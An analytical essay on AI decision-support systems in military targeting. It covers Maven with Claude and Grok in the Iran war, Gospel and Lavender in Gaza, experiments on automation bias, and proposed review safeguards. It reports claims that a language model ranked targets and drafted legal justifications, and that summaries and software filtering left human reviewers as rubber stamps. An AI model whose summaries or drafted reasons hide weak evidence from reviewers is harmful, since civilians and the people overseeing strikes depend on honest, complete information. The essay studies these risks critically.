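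Allies would have to agree on data as well as principles. Tollast and colleagues warn that one country's system may mark a site as a danger to civilians while an ally's unconnected system lists it as a legitimate target. They also found that British staff had no common understanding of how the Digital Targeting Web would change their jobs, although officials had already adopted the principle "automation by default, human by exception". If governments agree on the exceptions only after the software is finished, its designers will already have chosen many of them.

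## How decision support tools shorten and narrow review

The United States already uses much of that software. The Maven Smart System grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

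### From sensor to strike in Maven

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It relies heavily on Palantir's documents and official demonstrations, so it is a better guide to what Maven can do than to how carefully a tired crew uses it.

Suppose Maven is monitoring the town with the warehouse and the clinic. It starts by collecting data. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added more since. These sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also lists the military's own databases of known sites, where the clinic might still appear as a storehouse.

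Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, then search the pictures. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around places that forces must not attack. A truck at the warehouse door might get a yellow box, but the clinic would get a blue one only if somebody had recorded it as a clinic.

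In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker describes how Maven users turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The detection then appears on a board whose columns represent stages of the process, and staff move it from left to right. Maven also ranks the aircraft and munitions that could carry out the strike. In the public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, and Maven either passes the package to someone else for approval or sends it on for execution, depending on who is using it. After the strike, the same screen shows the damage.

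People therefore make several decisions along the way. After more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a Central Command official said that Maven had only found potential targets and that people had double-checked its recommendations. But neither a target's position on the board nor a signed approval shows how carefully anyone examined the target.

### What the language models did in Iran

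The models that draw the boxes are years older than the language models in Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, onto classified networks. CSIS reports that language models let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Accounts differ on what Claude did in the 2026 war. Albergotti reports that it scanned and summarised documents. Defense One calls it an add-on that coordinates other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets. Baker agrees that language models do not detect targets or match weapons to them.

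Other reports give Claude a larger role. According to Washington Post sources summarised in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites CNN sources who said that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times describes the largest role, stating that Claude ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

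The accounts may differ partly in wording. The statement that "Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets" could be true even if computer vision and old databases proposed all of them. The claims about ranking and legal drafting are harder to reconcile with the more modest accounts, and the Pentagon has not published anything that would show whether those claims are true.

The military relied on a version of xAI's Grok as well as Claude, according to a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Common Dreams reports that Grok helped the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but Control Plane's *The Pentagon Used xAI's Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026) attributes that figure to the wider system of which Grok was a part. The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was defending the power supply of an xAI data centre in court, as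 L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* explains. The Marine Corps planned to use Maven without Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, so the language model seems to be replaceable.

Even a model that only summarises can weaken review, so the dispute matters less here than the headlines suggest. If a 40-page file on the warehouse has one line about patients crossing the road and the summary leaves it out, a lawyer who reads only the summary won't ask about the patients.

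### Fewer people

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) compares 20 soldiers using Maven with the 2,000 people who worked on targeting in 2003. Probasco interviewed people involved in the Scarlet Dragon exercises and attended one of them. Probasco reports that the small team matched the performance of the 2003 team, which had a reputation as the most efficient in American history. The study gives no error rate for either team. The units in the exercises fired at practice targets, so the results can't show how often a team of 20 would mistake a school for a barracks.

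A smaller staff also knows less. Suppose that one officer in 500 happens to know that the building across the road is a clinic. A staff of 2,000 has a 98% chance of including such an officer (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰⁰), while a staff of 20 has a 4% chance. The real difference is smaller, because most of the 2,000 would never have seen the file, and in Belgrade nobody asked the people who knew where the embassy was. Many of Maven's 100,000 users must have local knowledge, but that helps only if they see the file.

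### Fewer hand-offs

Before Maven, staff used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, a team took 743 minutes to find an inflatable tank in satellite images and pass its location to a Marine missile unit. By 2024 this took less than one minute, according to a general cited in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

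A hand-off puts the target in front of a new person, who may ask why it is there. When everyone works from one screen, the weapons specialist and the lawyer see the same entry as the analyst and can easily repeat the analyst's mistake, as the reviewers did before the embassy bombing. Still, hardly anyone would want to restore the 12 hours, because copying data between systems causes mistakes and a target waiting in a queue gets no scrutiny.

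A shared screen could also help someone who objects. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had to find the right person by phone, whereas a warning attached to the target in Maven could reach everyone who handled it. CSIS describes how users validate the software's labels, but not how a user would attach a lasting objection.

The strongest argument for combining the systems is that it frees time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis, or three minutes for each of six targets. If software did all the collecting, the same analyst could spend 100 minutes on each of the six, or three minutes on each of 200.

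Jack Shanahan, a retired general who also led the project, fears that officers will choose the 200. He told a Stanford workshop that "Type A" personalities in the military may use the extra time to make more decisions rather than better ones (Bloomberg, 2026). The software doesn't force that choice, which depends on what commanders ask for and reward. The goal that came out of Scarlet Dragon was a number of decisions.

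### Less time for each target

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour leaves each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. People often misreport this figure. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026) says Central Command claims to generate 1,000 targets an hour, but Probasco describes the figure as something Army leaders hoped to achieve, and it includes targets that staff dismiss as well as those they choose. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw Maven's introduction at Central Command, told an audience that the command could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, which is a much slower rate but still very high.

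Counting dismissals makes the goal less alarming. If staff could dismiss 900 obvious false alarms in 10 seconds each, they would have about ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. If most of the 1,000 were plausible targets, an average of 72 seconds each would leave very little time to review the files.

A fuller review takes far longer. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a civilian-harm specialist each spend half an hour on every target. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 1,500 person-hours, or more than six days for twenty people working 12-hour shifts. To finish in one day, they would have to cut each half-hour review to less than five minutes.

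| Time that 20 people have for 1,000 targets | Person-hours | If each target gets one review | If each target gets three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 | 72 seconds | 24 seconds each |
| One day | 240 | 14 minutes | 4.8 minutes each |
| Two days | 480 | 29 minutes | 9.6 minutes each |
| Just over six days | 1,500 | 90 minutes | 30 minutes each |

The alternative is to use more people. A staff of 125 could do all three reviews in one day.

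By this arithmetic, the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war would have needed 1,500 hours of review. That does not show that nobody had time to check them, because staff can review fixed sites in advance. Twenty people working eight-hour days could have done the work in the two weeks before the war. Defense One infers from the strike on the school in Minab that targets moved faster than people could validate them, but that site had been on an American list for years.

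The final recheck can't be done that early because it takes place in the last 24 to 48 hours. In the table, 20 people have 14 to 29 minutes per target for this recheck. That might be enough time to compare a new satellite image with an old one, but perhaps not to investigate anything unusual.

The number of targets had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, or about 430 a day, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The strain on reviewers depends on how many of these targets were new, but no public figures separate new targets from those staff had prepared before the war. Steve Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' windows for review were "exceedingly small", but gave no number.

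### Options that never reach the screen

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can consider only what the software displays. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US special operations forces, describes the danger of option narrowing, in which software picks out one "best" target and discards the alternatives before a commander sees them. The commander's job shrinks from choosing among several possibilities to approving the only one left.

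Talbert distinguishes option narrowing from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give the machine's advice too much weight. The Patriot crews in 2003 had evidence against the software's classification but discounted it. With option narrowing, they would never have seen that evidence.

Suppose the software gives a 70% chance that the warehouse is a rocket store and a 25% chance that it belongs to the clinic. A commander who saw both figures might well send a drone for another look. If the screen shows only "rocket store", nothing on it prompts the commander to wait.

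Ranking weapons can also narrow the choice. A list that favours a short time to strike will place an option such as "wait until the clinic closes" near the bottom, and software that ranks only aircraft and bombs may omit it. Maven may well take account of civilians in other ways, since CSIS says the interface should show where they are. But Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". That may be changing, as Palantir was promoting its work on civilian protection by November 2026, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

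Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring video from a hotel when a man from the opposing team left through a side exit with his head down, in a simple disguise. The software didn't recognise him and ranked that camera's feed below better matches. When another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the footage still existed and someone had a reason to look at it. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration rather than proof.

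Some filtering is unavoidable, because nobody can look at 179 sources at once. Human analysts filter too, and they miss things that software finds, though finding more doesn't always help civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most American sensors were pointed at the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

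In that case the software gave the commander an additional target but no information about who was in it. Somebody still had to ask whether the vehicle belonged to an enemy force or was passing traffic, and the detection made that question urgent.

Shabibi also studied Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but it would be wrong to attribute this to Maven, because the Pentagon has not revealed which strikes it supported and the first Trump administration was relaxing oversight of such strikes at the time.

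Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations and alternative targets, even if that takes longer, though he doesn't want to slow everything down.

### Reasons that software drafts

Software may also be writing some of the legal justifications for targeting, according to Military Times. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, mentions reports that the Pentagon used AI to evaluate whether its targeting was legal. No examples of these justifications are public, so their dangers can only be inferred.

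Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, found that making analysts explain their reasoning exposed gaps in it. An analyst who has to write down why a warehouse is a lawful target may notice that the only source is an informant's report from two years ago. If a language model writes a fluent justification from the same report, the analyst who signs it may never notice the weakness, and the reviewing lawyer will read something that sounds carefully reasoned.

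The draft could also lead to circular reporting, as in Belgrade, because a claim the model copied from the database would appear in the file twice.

A well-designed tool could instead make legal review more thorough. It could show the age and source of each fact beside every sentence, or withhold the paragraph when the latest image is too old. It might also save a lawyer an hour of typing, which the lawyer could spend questioning the analyst. But if the lawyer gets only the finished paragraph and a request to approve it, the lawyer loses the conversation with the analyst that made the review useful.

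### "The AI already checked that"

Talbert calls this one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres. The person who says it may be right that the software checked something, but wrong about what it checked. Computer vision can confirm that the object in a picture is a building, and a database search can confirm that the building is not on the no-strike list, but neither check shows that there are no patients inside.

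CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Published figures on accuracy are old and inconsistent. In 2024, Bloomberg reported Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. However, the director of the agency then running much of the programme said its models matched or exceeded human performance. In 2021, the Air Force found that an experimental targeting program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Today's models may be much better, but a reviewer who takes a high confidence score to mean that somebody has verified the target could still be badly misled.

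Misplaced trust can cancel out the benefit of a good tool. In the earlier example, one careful reviewer caught 60% of 20 wrong targets and left 8. Suppose that a reviewer who believes the software has already checked the targets catches only 20%. The software would then have to remove 10 of the 20 errors beforehand to leave the same 8. If it removed 15, only 4 would remain, an improvement despite the less careful review. Whether the tool helps depends on how many errors it finds and how much less carefully people look, and nobody has published either number for Maven.

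Lewis told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks the most important factor is whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Gospel, a system Israel had already used in a 2021 conflict, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to an enemy and recommends them to a human analyst. Lavender, a database of people, reportedly linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad at one point.

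Israel wanted more targets because its air force had run out of them in 2014 and 2021. It set up a targeting directorate in 2019, with hundreds of staff. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said the directorate produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year previously. That is about 730 times as fast. An Israeli lecturer gave NPR figures that imply a smaller increase, of about 50 to 120 times. The lecturer said 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and the Gospel 200 in 10 to 12 days. Either increase would overwhelm reviewers if their numbers stayed the same.

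The Gospel also had a gap in its data, according to an after-action report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. Analysts had discarded intelligence about places they examined and decided were not targets. The software therefore had examples of targets but not of non-targets, and could not learn from the analysts' reasons for rejecting a place. The institute hoped that Israel had since fixed this.

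Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. They said that in earlier wars, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target before a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders pressed for more targets and the process became much faster. The army checked a sample of Lavender's list, found it about 90% accurate, and approved the tool for wide use.

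One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If 20 people worked at that pace, they could review all 37,000 names in a little over 10 hours. At half an hour per name, they would need 77 days of 12-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, it would include 3,700 men with no real link to either group, and a reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name would have little chance of finding them. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime a junior militant was not worth the time needed for a full check.

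The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the database only helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case. The denial and the testimony may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination in its directives while its officers, under pressure for more targets, spend 20 seconds on it. An outsider would need the records of individual reviews to find out how often that happened.

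The officers also said that commanders had set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill, a problem that slower review would not have solved. For a junior militant, the limit was 15 in the first week of the war. At one point it was as low as five, and one officer said it had been as high as 20. For the most senior Hamas officials it was more than 100. Some officers said that the army preferred to attack low-ranking men at home, where they were easier to find, and often used unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house. The military denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

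If ten strikes on junior suspects each killed 15 bystanders, the most the limit allowed, and the software had misidentified one suspect, the strikes would kill nine militants and 151 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent one strike and save 16 civilians. Lowering the limit to five would save 100, even if the software made the same mistake. These totals are a worst case, since real strikes would often kill fewer people than the limit allowed. But on the officers' account, most of the danger to civilians came from the limit commanders had chosen, and an analyst who spent an hour on each name instead of 20 seconds would have had no authority to change it.

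## Experiments on deference to machine advice and on ways to reduce it

An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, adding no judgement of their own, shows automation bias if the machine's accuracy does not justify that much trust. The bias can lead people to act on bad advice, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm, as a reviewer might let a clinic through as a target because Maven had not flagged it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, as the Vincennes crew did. The same officer can show both, by accepting a wrong target from the software and ignoring its correct warning about another.

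Testimony and accident inquiries can't show how common either fault is. Experiments give a better idea, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

### Aircraft in seven or ten seconds

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had been to university.

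Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to answer in each. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it.

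The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which anyone could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

The paper also gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, counting only the rounds with wrong advice. This error was possible only in those rounds, which were about half of the 516. The cadets' 20 errors in about 258 rounds come to 7.8%, and the same calculation for civilians gives 18.0%. The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

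Even the higher rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer. Cadets got 77% right in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, the AI contradicted a correct answer about 199 times, and they deferred to it in 10% of those cases. Civilians got only 52% right in practice, hardly better than chance, and by the same estimate they deferred about a third of the time. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the gap may come from skill at recognising aircraft. But the gap remained when the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

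Cadets appeared to reject correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, much more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Only about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean they refused it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. At 77% accuracy, there would be about 199 such rounds, leaving about 30 refusals in 59 real disagreements. The two groups may therefore differ in their aversion more than the similar percentages suggest.

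Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's description. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had had extensive testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. (The paper's text and tables give different overall rates of switching, so the ratio is safer to use than the rates themselves.)

### What the cadets' result leaves open

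West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the result, although they say they can't prove it. Cadets scored about twice as high on AI knowledge, but in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted errors and a person's background in AI did not. General military training, the way the academy selects people, or greater effort by the cadets could also explain the result. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

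The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes. They worked alone and had not just come off a night shift, no commander was waiting for their answers, and no lives were at stake. The design also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

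The advice was also wrong half the time, which would be a very poor record for a real system. More accurate software may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Every participant also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which may itself have reduced deference. An analyst who opens Maven and finds a yellow box already around a warehouse sees the machine's answer before forming their own.

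Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment therefore shows that some future officers can resist bad advice under favourable conditions, but it is little evidence of how a tired sergeant would respond to such advice on the 300th target of the day.

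### A little knowledge of AI

The aircraft task and the civilian data come from an earlier experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to learn how people's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience) affects their reliance on it.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Someone who knows nothing about AI may be wary of it, while someone who knows a little may be impressed without knowing where it fails.

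The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among participants who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI used the advice accurately only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

The curve is shallow, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so the survey can't show what a training course would do. But it is a reason for armies to be careful with short courses. An afternoon's introduction to Maven might make a suspicious officer overconfident, and a command that measured only whether staff used the software would count the course as a success.

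### Officers who trusted the software less

Israeli researchers Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran a more realistic test for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

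The result seriously challenges the assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compares trust in two sources, so it can't show whether participants trusted either the right amount. In a hypothetical case, if only half of the proposed strikes from each source were sound, and officers approved 80% of the human analysts' proposals and 70% of the software's, the researchers would find algorithm aversion even though the officers had approved far too many strikes in both groups.

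For the same reason, closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led people to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. They also made people more willing to act on it, which is good only if the advice is sound. In a summary on the same page, a reader adds that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, which explaining the algorithm would not correct.

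The finding is hard to reconcile with the officers' testimony about Lavender, possibly because the participants had no target quota and no commander had told them that the list was accurate enough. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the officers were deferring to a policy as much as to a machine, and training them to be sceptical of algorithms would have made little difference.

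Distrust of software also does little to limit strikes when the software generates far more targets than people would. Shereshevsky contrasts a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with software that could generate 50 a day. If officers approved 90% of the staff's targets and only 30% of the software's, they would approve 90 strikes a year from the staff and about 5,500 from the software.

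In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and other Australian researchers asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes armed and sometimes carrying a phone or camera, and could click the mouse to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, either right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants made the right decision.

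The task was hard enough for the labels to help. In one series, participants did much worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, often shooting someone harmless. The published estimates imply that, in the clearer footage, they were right about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. Correct labels might have prevented many of these errors, but the trainees seem to have relied on what they saw themselves.

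The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a blunt warning about AI might reduce useful reliance on it as well as automation bias.

### When people give way

American participants in another pair of experiments deferred far more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot that agreed or disagreed at random, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile.

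Participants committed to an answer before hearing from a robot that had introduced itself as fallible. When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in a laboratory changed their answer 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online after the robot disagreed.

Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. In the online experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Taking advice from a more capable partner is sensible, but they had no evidence that the robot was more capable.

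Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real targeting, and none of their participants took part as a soldier. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the difference in what participants could check looks important. The cadets could compare a wing with the guide, and the Australians could look at what the stranger was holding, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a picture. Those who were surest of that memory were the most likely to keep their answer.

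A reviewer in an operations centre may be in a similar position. If the file on the warehouse contains only an overhead image of its roof and a label reading "rocket store", the reviewer can't see what is inside and has little basis for disagreeing. People probably resist bad advice best when they have evidence of their own.

There is less evidence about teams. The US Air Force trial at Nellis compared the quality of human and machine plans but did not test whether people would accept a bad plan from the software. This matters because Breaking Defense (2026) reports that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Kahn and colleagues recommend experiments on teams, partly to learn what happens when staff are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than they should.

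### What four changes would cost

Talbert, the Army Reserve officer who described option narrowing, proposes four changes to how staff work with targeting software. He acknowledges that the changes take time but does not say how much. The times in this table are invented to illustrate the scale.

| Change | Extra time | Person-hours for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| One person finds the target and another approves it | 10 minutes per target | 167 |
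| Analysts record a judgement before they see the software's confidence score | 3 minutes per target | 50 |
| The person authorising the strike gives a one-sentence reason | 30 seconds per target | 8 |
| Objecting takes no more effort than approving | 20 minutes for each of 50 extra objections | 17 |

Together they come to about 242 person-hours, or one 12-hour day for 20 people. A staff with weeks to prepare a list of fixed sites would easily have time for that. A staff trying to make 1,000 decisions in an hour would not have time even for the one-sentence reason, which would take 30 of the 72 seconds each person has per decision.

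### A separate approver

Talbert wants one person to find a target with AI and another to authorise the strike, if there are enough people. The US already handles dynamic targets roughly this way. A small unit could use a short break or a second check instead.

The Israeli experiments are the nearest evidence on whether it helps to have one person or system find a target and another person approve it. Participants judged targets found by another person or by software, and were more wary of the software's. But no comparison group judged targets its members had found themselves, so the separation may not have caused the wariness. The hiring experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that a second person helps most by arriving with a different opinion, which is unlikely if the approver starts by reading the finder's conclusion.

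This safeguard can weaken without anyone breaking a rule if the finder and the approver each rely on the other to check carefully. A command could make that less likely by requiring the approver to open one source the finder did not use. This step would take up most of the ten minutes, and a busy command would be tempted to cut it first.

### A first judgement before the score

Under Talbert's second proposal, the software shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. This is meant to keep the analyst from anchoring on the score.

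*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested similar ideas on civilians. It studied "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they rely on AI. Holbrook and colleagues describe the task as planning healthy meals and give two examples of such features: a compulsory period of thought before the advice appears, and advice that appears only on request. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but it mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People also tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less, so an army that chose its software by user preference might reject the safer version.

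Talbert's version is milder than the procedure in the aircraft experiments, where participants answered before they saw any recommendation. The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but everyone in that study answered first, so we can't tell how much answering first helped. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most changed their answers when the robot disagreed. A first judgement probably offers little protection if the analyst has nothing to base it on. The three minutes in the table are for looking at the images and sources, and recording the judgement takes only a few seconds.

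The score should still appear afterwards. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser they believed was well tested, which is the right response if the description is true.

Analysts in a hurry will soon learn to enter "valid" for every target just to see the score. The records might reveal this if first judgements took two seconds or never differed from the software's recommendation. They could also show how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the score and, where somebody later established the facts, whether the change was for the better.

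### One sentence of reasons

Talbert also proposes that the person authorising a strike briefly explain why the target meets the criteria at that moment. The strike would be delayed if they couldn't do so in plain words.

A useful sentence for the warehouse might be "Drone video from 11:40 shows men carrying rockets in, and the clinic is closed today." A reader can check both facts, and one who knows that the clinic opens on Fridays can object. The sentence "Valid military target in line with the commander's guidance" would be equally true of every warehouse on the list.

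The nearest experimental evidence again comes from experiments on cognitive forcing, because writing a reason also makes someone think before accepting advice. But this is an analogy, and a person can write a sentence without much thought. Todd Huntley's experience as a Navy lawyer is more encouraging, but he could ask a follow-up question when an answer was vague.

The Israeli result suggests that it matters who supplies the reasons. The sentence might only make the officer more willing to strike if the software drafted it.

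This takes the least effort of Talbert's measures and is perhaps the easiest to reduce to a formality. Within a week, somebody will find a sentence that always passes, and colleagues will paste it in. Talbert says the measure works only where commanders treat justification as a professional duty. A commander could discourage copying by spending five minutes each day reading a few sentences aloud and asking where the facts came from, which would make a stock phrase embarrassing.

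### An easy way to object

Talbert argues that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. He wants the two to take equal effort, with the underlying evidence easy to access.

The aircraft and robot experiments already met the first condition, because participants could keep or change their answer with about the same effort. The cadets rarely gave way to wrong advice, but Holbrook's participants usually gave way when the robot disagreed. Neither study varied the number of clicks, so extra effort may still discourage objections, but removing it evidently doesn't make people disagree. Quick access to the evidence may matter more, because it gives a doubtful analyst something to check.

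Staff spend most of the time answering objections, many of which will be mistaken. In the table, 50 extra objections took 17 hours. If five of them each stopped a wrong strike, staff would have spent about three and a half hours per prevented error, which seems very little for a fixed site. But if the target is a launcher that leaves in 15 minutes, even one 20-minute objection means losing it.

An objection button becomes a formality when nobody has time to deal with the objections. They pile up, a supervisor starts closing them in batches, and analysts stop pressing the button. It can also fail through overuse. An analyst who fears blame may object to everything, and colleagues will then dismiss a real warning along with the rest. To prevent both, a command would need to name the person who answers each objection and tell the analyst what that person found.

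### Testing whether the checks still work

Talbert expects staff to invent workarounds and warns that ritual compliance can destroy the judgement the measures are meant to protect. He would reserve the measures for decisions with irreversible consequences and relax some of them in missile defence. He doubts that any of them will last if careers depend on speed alone.

Exercises such as Scarlet Dragon could reveal the decay, which paperwork alone can't. Organisers could plant errors in the practice files, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and randomly assign teams to work with or without one of Talbert's measures. If the measure raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, about 100 reviews of planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Organisers could repeat the test with the same staff six months later to see whether the benefit had lasted.

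## The Minab school strike, layer by layer

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American target list had recorded the school as a military building.

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) examined about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years and found that a wall separated the school from the base and that the school had its own street entrance. It also concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the buildings, because each strike had landed directly on a separate structure. According to Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab*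 (2026), the attackers selected 13 structures, of which 12 were in the base and one was the school.

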